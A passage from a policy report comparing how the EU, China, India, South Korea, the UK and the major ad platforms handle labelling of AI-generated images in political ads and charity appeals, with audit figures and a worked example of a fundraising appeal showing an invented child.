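Political ads in the EU must also comply with Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Each ad must state that it is political, name the sponsor, identify any election or law it concerns, and disclose whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. It must direct people to a longer notice that includes how much the sponsor spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU.

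The notice covers AI only in connection with targeting. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an online ad must disclose in the notice whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. The advertiser doesn't have to disclose there that AI made the pictures, because only the AI Act requires that disclosure. A deepfake of a candidate therefore needs both an AI label and a political label. An ad with real photographs and AI targeting needs the political label and a line about AI in its notice.

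The regulation covers issue campaigns as well as parties. An ad counts as political if it is designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. An ad asking people to back a transport bill like the one in Dubey and colleagues' experiment would qualify. An appeal to eat less meat or feed hungry children normally would not, unless it was linked to a vote or a proposed law.

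Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. It said the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to so many ads, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. The regulation restricts the targeting that their business is built on, because advertisers can use personal data to target political ads only if people have explicitly consented to that use.

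Meta's withdrawal also covered ads on social issues, a category that includes immigration and environmental politics. It therefore affected charities that campaign on refugees or the climate, even when their ads fell outside the regulation's definition. Parties and charities can still post unpaid AI images on these platforms. The AI Act applies to those posts, but the political ad notices are less likely to.

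### Four other approaches

China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom place the main responsibility on different people.

| Country | Who must act | What the rules require | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services, platforms and users | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content | At all times, since September 2025 |
| India | AI tools and platforms, plus parties and candidates | Labels on realistic synthetic content | At all times since February 2026, with extra instructions for election campaigns |
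| South Korea | Anyone campaigning in an election | No realistic AI content, even with a label | Last 90 days before the vote; labels required earlier |
| United Kingdom | Whoever promotes political material | The promoter's name and address, but no AI label | At all times for paid digital political ads |

Under China's labelling measures, an AI service must add a visible label to an image and record its own name in the file's metadata. A user who posts the image must declare that AI made it. The platform then checks the metadata and classifies the post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, or suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI.

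The "suspected" category could easily catch real photographs, because ordinary detectors often flag them by mistake. The system also has a gap, because an AI service may supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service keeps a record for at least six months. China's internet regulator said in February 2026 that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content.

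India's rules define synthetic content partly by whether people are likely to find it indistinguishable from a real person or event. An invented child can meet that definition without resembling anyone real, so India avoids the EU's argument over the word "existing". Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare it and take steps to check their answers.

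The Election Commission of India went further for campaigns in October 2025, before the state election in Bihar. It told parties and candidates to label AI content across at least 10% of the visible area and to remove misleading fakes within three hours of learning about them. The instruction also covers flattering content, so a candidate who approves an AI translation of a speech must label it. Neither Florida nor Minnesota would require that.

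In September 2025 the Patna High Court ordered the Congress party to take down an AI video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his late mother. In India, then, a label doesn't always protect an AI video from removal if its content is objectionable.

South Korea's election law is the strictest of the four. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may campaign with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. The ban applies even if the person shown consents, so candidates can't use realistic avatars of themselves. Yoon Suk Yeol did this in his 2022 presidential campaign, before the ban existed. The law doesn't seem to require that the material show a real person, so it would probably cover the invented nurse whom Minnesota's law misses.

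People who break South Korea's ban face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The country's National Election Commission reported 388 violations before the general election of April 2024, the first national vote under the ban. That count does not include any fakes that officials missed.

The United Kingdom has no general duty to label AI images. Digital political ads must name their promoter, and broadcasters can't carry political advertising, including ads from campaign groups on controversial public issues. Charity appeals come mainly under consumer law, fraud law, and the fundraising and advertising codes.

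British election law bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the person making the statement had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 an election court overturned the MP Phil Woolas's victory under this rule because of claims about a rival in his campaign literature. The rule would apply to a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. It would probably not apply to a fake speech about closing two hospitals, because judges have distinguished attacks on a candidate's character from false claims about their politics.

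## What rules do ad platforms, advertising bodies and charity regulators set?

A charity that uses an AI-generated image of an invented child in a British or American appeal will usually break no election or AI law. The ad must still follow the rules of the platform that carries it and, in Britain, the advertising and fundraising codes. Platform rules depend mostly on how the advertiser made the image, while the codes depend on whether the ad misleads people.

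### Declaring AI to a platform

| Platform | When an advertiser must declare AI | What viewers see | If the advertiser doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Realistic AI content in election, political and social-issue ads | A notice on the ad and in a public archive | Meta rejects the ad and may penalise repeat offenders |
| Google and YouTube | Realistic synthetic content in election ads | A label in the ad, which Google or the advertiser adds depending on the format | At least seven days' warning before Google suspends the account |
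| TikTok | Any ad that AI made or significantly changed (TikTok bans political ads) | A label below the video, or the advertiser's own notice | TikTok rejects or restricts the ad |
| X (rules for posts) | Never, though users can add a label | A visible label, if the user or X adds one | X prohibits some kinds of manipulated media outright |

Meta's rule is the only one of these written for issue groups as well as candidates. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to declare a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, if they used an outside AI tool to show a real person doing something they didn't do, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or a realistic event that didn't happen. The rule therefore covers the invented nurse, which Minnesota's law does not.

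The policy's change log shows that Meta has narrowed the wording. An earlier version applied to anything "digitally created or altered", but the current one mentions only third-party generative AI tools. Advertisers therefore no longer seem to have to declare a fake made by hand in an ordinary photo editor.

A charity must also work out whether its ad is about a "social issue". An appeal for refugees probably is, since Meta's category includes immigration, but an appeal for school meals may not be. Meta checks undeclared ads itself, but Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, from a 2022 audit, reports that Facebook often missed political ads that advertisers hadn't declared and wrongly flagged others as political. The ads it missed also disappeared from its public archive.

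When an advertiser declares that it used AI, Meta (2026) notes this on the ad and in its Ad Library, which keeps political and issue ads for seven years. Meta also blocks new political and issue ads in the last week of an American election campaign, although ads that have already run can continue. A sponsor therefore can't launch a new deepfake as a Facebook ad the day before a vote, when its target would have little time to reply, but can still publish it as an ordinary post.

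Google's rule applies only to election ads. In the United States, Google's *Political content* defines these as ads featuring a federal or state candidate or officeholder, a party, or a state ballot measure. The definition excludes climate appeals that name no politician and ads about mayoral races. The rule covers "real or realistic-looking people or events" in election ads, but exempts edits that don't affect the ad's claims, such as cropping, colour correction and background changes that don't realistically depict actual events.

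Advertisers on Google declare AI-generated images by ticking a box in the campaign settings. Google then labels ads in mobile feeds, in YouTube Shorts and before or during videos. For every other format, the advertiser must write a prominent notice, such as "This image does not depict real events." Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account, so a campaign that breaks the rule six days before a vote could keep its account past election day, though Google could presumably still reject the ad.

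Unlike both companies, TikTok bans paid political ads altogether, including ads for or against policy proposals (*Politics, Governments, and Elections*). A group couldn't pay TikTok to promote the transport bill from Dubey and colleagues' experiment, with or without AI images. Just before the 2024 American election, however, TikTok approved some test ads containing election disinformation that the campaign group Global Witness had submitted, according to Fortune (2024). TikTok said that four had passed the first stage of moderation by mistake but never ran.

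Charity appeals on TikTok must follow the same AI rule as every other ad. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* policy requires ads that AI made or significantly changed to carry either TikTok's AI label or the advertiser's own "clear disclaimer, caption, watermark, or sticker". TikTok's label stays at the bottom of the video for the whole ad, and viewers can click it for an explanation.

TikTok's policy does not require a label for lighting adjustments or for "removing or modifying backgrounds". But Stellar Search, a marketing agency, tells its clients that an AI-generated background is enough to need one. Both positions can hold if replacing a plain wall counts as modifying a background and inventing a refugee camp behind a real person does not, but an advertiser could easily draw the line elsewhere. TikTok advises advertisers who are unsure to add the label.

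X has the loosest rules of the four. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the platforms' rules for ordinary posts and found that only X didn't explicitly require users to label their AI content. This may help explain why Gueorguieva and colleagues found no labels on the 505 flagged campaign posts they checked there. Instagram's rule for posts covers realistic video and audio but not still images, so a refugee charity would have to declare an AI photograph if it paid Meta to show it, but could post the same picture on Instagram for free without declaring it.

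### Labels outside elections

Google has a separate system for ads that aren't about elections. In July 2026 it introduced a setting that lets advertisers mark an ad as made or edited with AI, and began allowing them to put AI labels on the images themselves, according to Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026). Google warns that using the setting doesn't guarantee that an ad complies with the law.

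Google puts an AI label on the ad itself only where the law requires one, currently in the EU, India and New York state. Elsewhere, according to the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the information appears in a panel called "How this ad was made", which viewers open through the three-dot menu. If a British charity marked its picture of an invented child as AI-generated, viewers in Paris would see a label on the ad, but viewers in London would have to open the panel to find out. The firm also notes that Google doesn't require advertisers to label all AI ads.

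Since June 2026 Meta has looked for signs of outside AI tools in every kind of ad, even if the advertiser hasn't declared them. When it finds them, it adds an "AI info" label to the "About this ad" screen, which is also behind the three-dot menu. In the AAPC Foundation's experiment, many people missed a small label on the ad itself, so very few are likely to find one in a menu.

### Ads built with the platforms' own tools

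Meta doesn't require political advertisers to disclose their use of its own AI tools, because it knows when they have used them. *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) described how the company labelled ads made with these tools. Minor edits got no label. Significant edits got one either in the three-dot menu or next to the word "Sponsored". If the tool had produced a photorealistic human, the label had to go next to "Sponsored", where people would see it.

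Meta has since weakened that last promise. Pavón's June 2026 update moved the labels into "About this ad", and a Meta help page now says only that a label will "sometimes" also appear next to "Sponsored", without explaining when. A charity ad with an image of a child generated by Meta's own software would once have been certain to get a visible label, but now it may not.

RTTNews reported in 2023 that Meta was barring political advertisers from its generative AI ad tools. If that ban still holds, the lack of a disclosure requirement for these tools matters little for elections.

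Google automatically labels some of the ads made with its own tools. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, it also adds provenance metadata and a SynthID watermark to the images and videos those tools generate. An investigator with a copy of the ad can test for these even when viewers see no label.

On TikTok, the dispute has been over who made the ad. The National Trust blamed TikTok's software for AI images that the charity had never chosen. The OECD's *Finji Accuses TikTok of Unauthorized, Harmful AI-Generated Ads* (2026) summarises an earlier accusation by the games publisher Finji that TikTok ran AI-altered versions of its ads although Finji had switched the AI tools off. The altered ads showed its characters as racist and sexualised stereotypes, and Finji learned about them from users. Both accounts come from the advertisers.

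### How often the rules work

The published audits mostly measure labels on unpaid posts, so they are only indirect evidence about ads. On 21 September 2026, as part of their audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them on four platforms. A day later they checked which posts the platforms had labelled.

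| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

Some of the misses were unavoidable, because two of the 17 files carried only a visible watermark and no machine-readable signal. Excluding those two, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. TikTok and YouTube both failed to label content from OpenAI's tools, although it carried signed metadata and a SynthID watermark.

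This test was also easy, because the files came straight from the generator and nobody had cropped, compressed or screenshotted them. Meta's new detection of AI in ads relies on the same kind of industry signals, so it will probably miss ads whose makers have removed those signals, deliberately or not. Still, Instagram has apparently improved. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, it labelled only 14% of uploads, though that test used different files.

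The team also collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with a few AI terms. Three researchers examined a sample of 500 by eye. Of the deepfakes they identified on the sensitive subjects, only 33% had a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers could count only the fakes they spotted, so the figure may not hold for more convincing ones. A tracker of AI in Germany's 2025 election campaign, described by AlgoSoc, found that 86% of the AI-generated posts lacked proper labelling.

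There is even less evidence about ads. A reporter for The Verge, in an article that AI Apps reposted in part, looked for AI disclosures on TikTok ads for several weeks and saw none, even on ads that looked AI-generated. Samsung had left the label off several AI videos. One person's feed is a tiny sample, and some of the suspected ads may not have used AI. Outright bans don't stop every ad either. In Hungary, according to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, political ads, including some deepfakes, kept running on Google's and Meta's platforms after both companies had stopped accepting them in the EU.

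Better ad archives would make a proper audit possible. Meta's and Google's libraries left AI labels out of their exported data, so researchers at the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics had to search by hand and found 71 examples. Meta's library now has more than 18 million American entries.

Gueorguieva and colleagues want platforms to collect advertisers' declarations in a central archive that election officials, journalists and researchers could search. They also point to Washington State, where campaigns must report whom they paid for ads that use synthetic media, how much they paid, and which audience the ads targeted. The records would still be incomplete, because a candidate may not know that a contractor used AI.

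### The advertising industry's tests

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) published a voluntary disclosure framework in January 2026. It calls for a label when AI materially affects an ad's authenticity, or the identity or representation of the people and things in it, in a way that could mislead consumers. Routine production work doesn't need a label, and the IAB advises against labelling everything. The framework combines labels that viewers can see with metadata that software can read.

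The IAB wrote its test for companies selling things, and an invented person matters less in their ads than in charity appeals. People don't buy toothpaste because they believe the man in the ad exists, but a charity donor is paying to help the child in the picture or someone like her. An invented beneficiary should therefore meet the IAB's test more easily than an invented toothpaste user, even if both pictures are equally realistic.

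Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has no general rule that advertisers must disclose AI. It applies the same code to every ad, however it was made, and the code forbids misleading ads. The industry committee that writes the code advises advertisers to consider whether people would be misled if they weren't told about the AI, and whether telling them would clarify the ad's message or contradict it. The second question reflects an older principle in the code that small print may clarify a claim but can't contradict it.

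Charity appeals fall under this code, but ads whose main purpose is to influence voters do not. The ASA can therefore rule against a British charity over an AI-generated image of a child, but not against a political party over an AI-generated image of a nurse in such an ad. The ASA can't fine advertisers, but it can publish its rulings and tell advertisers to withdraw ads. A published ruling may do more harm than a fine to a charity that depends on its reputation.

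### The fundraising code and charities' own policies

The Fundraising Regulator oversees charitable fundraising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its code requires fundraising to be legal, open, honest and respectful, and its AI guidance applies the same standards to the use of AI. Charities remain responsible for what they publish, including AI-generated images.

Each standard raises a different problem for an invented beneficiary. The law matters mostly for the picture's source, because a charity that feeds a real girl's photograph into an image generator, as Charity Right did for one scene, is processing her personal data. On honesty, the code forbids misleading people by omission as well as by false statements, so not disclosing the AI could be a breach if donors would think the girl in the picture is someone the charity helps. Openness favours disclosing it even if donors would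 not be misled.

Respect is the hardest standard to apply. Privacy is a reason to show an AI-generated girl instead of a real one, but the image may still raise concerns about stereotypes. Labelling it as AI-generated doesn't resolve either issue.

Charities' own policies can be much stricter than the code, or looser than some donors might expect. Mensen met een Missie refuses to use AI images, Plan Canada bans them with exceptions, and Charity Right uses them in ads for new supporters. The National Trust's case suggests that, for a ban to work, a charity also has to check its ad settings and agency contracts.

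### One appeal under every set of rules

Suppose a British charity runs school kitchens abroad. It generates a photorealistic picture of a hungry girl of about eight and publishes it with the words "£10 a month buys school meals for children like Amina". Amina doesn't exist, and the appeal doesn't mention AI.

| Rules | Does the charity have to disclose the AI? |
|---|---|
| Meta, paid ad | Only if hunger counts as a social issue where the ad runs |
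| Instagram, unpaid picture | No |
| Google and YouTube, paid ad | Not for British viewers |
| TikTok, paid ad | Yes |
| X, unpaid post | No |
| IAB framework | Probably, if the charity chose to follow it |
| UK advertising code | Only if people would otherwise be misled |
| UK fundraising code | Probably, because donors may take Amina for a real child |
| Plan Canada's policy | The charity couldn't use the picture without special approval |
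| Charity Right's policy | It could use the picture in an ad for new supporters |

The charity could defend itself under the two British codes. By writing "children like Amina", it doesn't promise that the money will reach her, the meals are real, and donors have long accepted stock photographs in such appeals. But a name makes people think of a particular child, and a picture that looks like a photograph encourages them to believe that somebody met her.

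If the text were changed to "Your £10 will feed Amina this month", the platforms' AI rules would apply in the same way, because the picture hasn't changed, but the appeal would make a false promise under the British codes. Adding an "AI-generated" label would satisfy TikTok's rule, but it shouldn't satisfy the ASA, because it would contradict the promise instead of clarifying it.

If the charity keeps that promise and replaces the AI image with a stock photograph of a child it has never met, it no longer has any duty to disclose AI, but the appeal is just as misleading.
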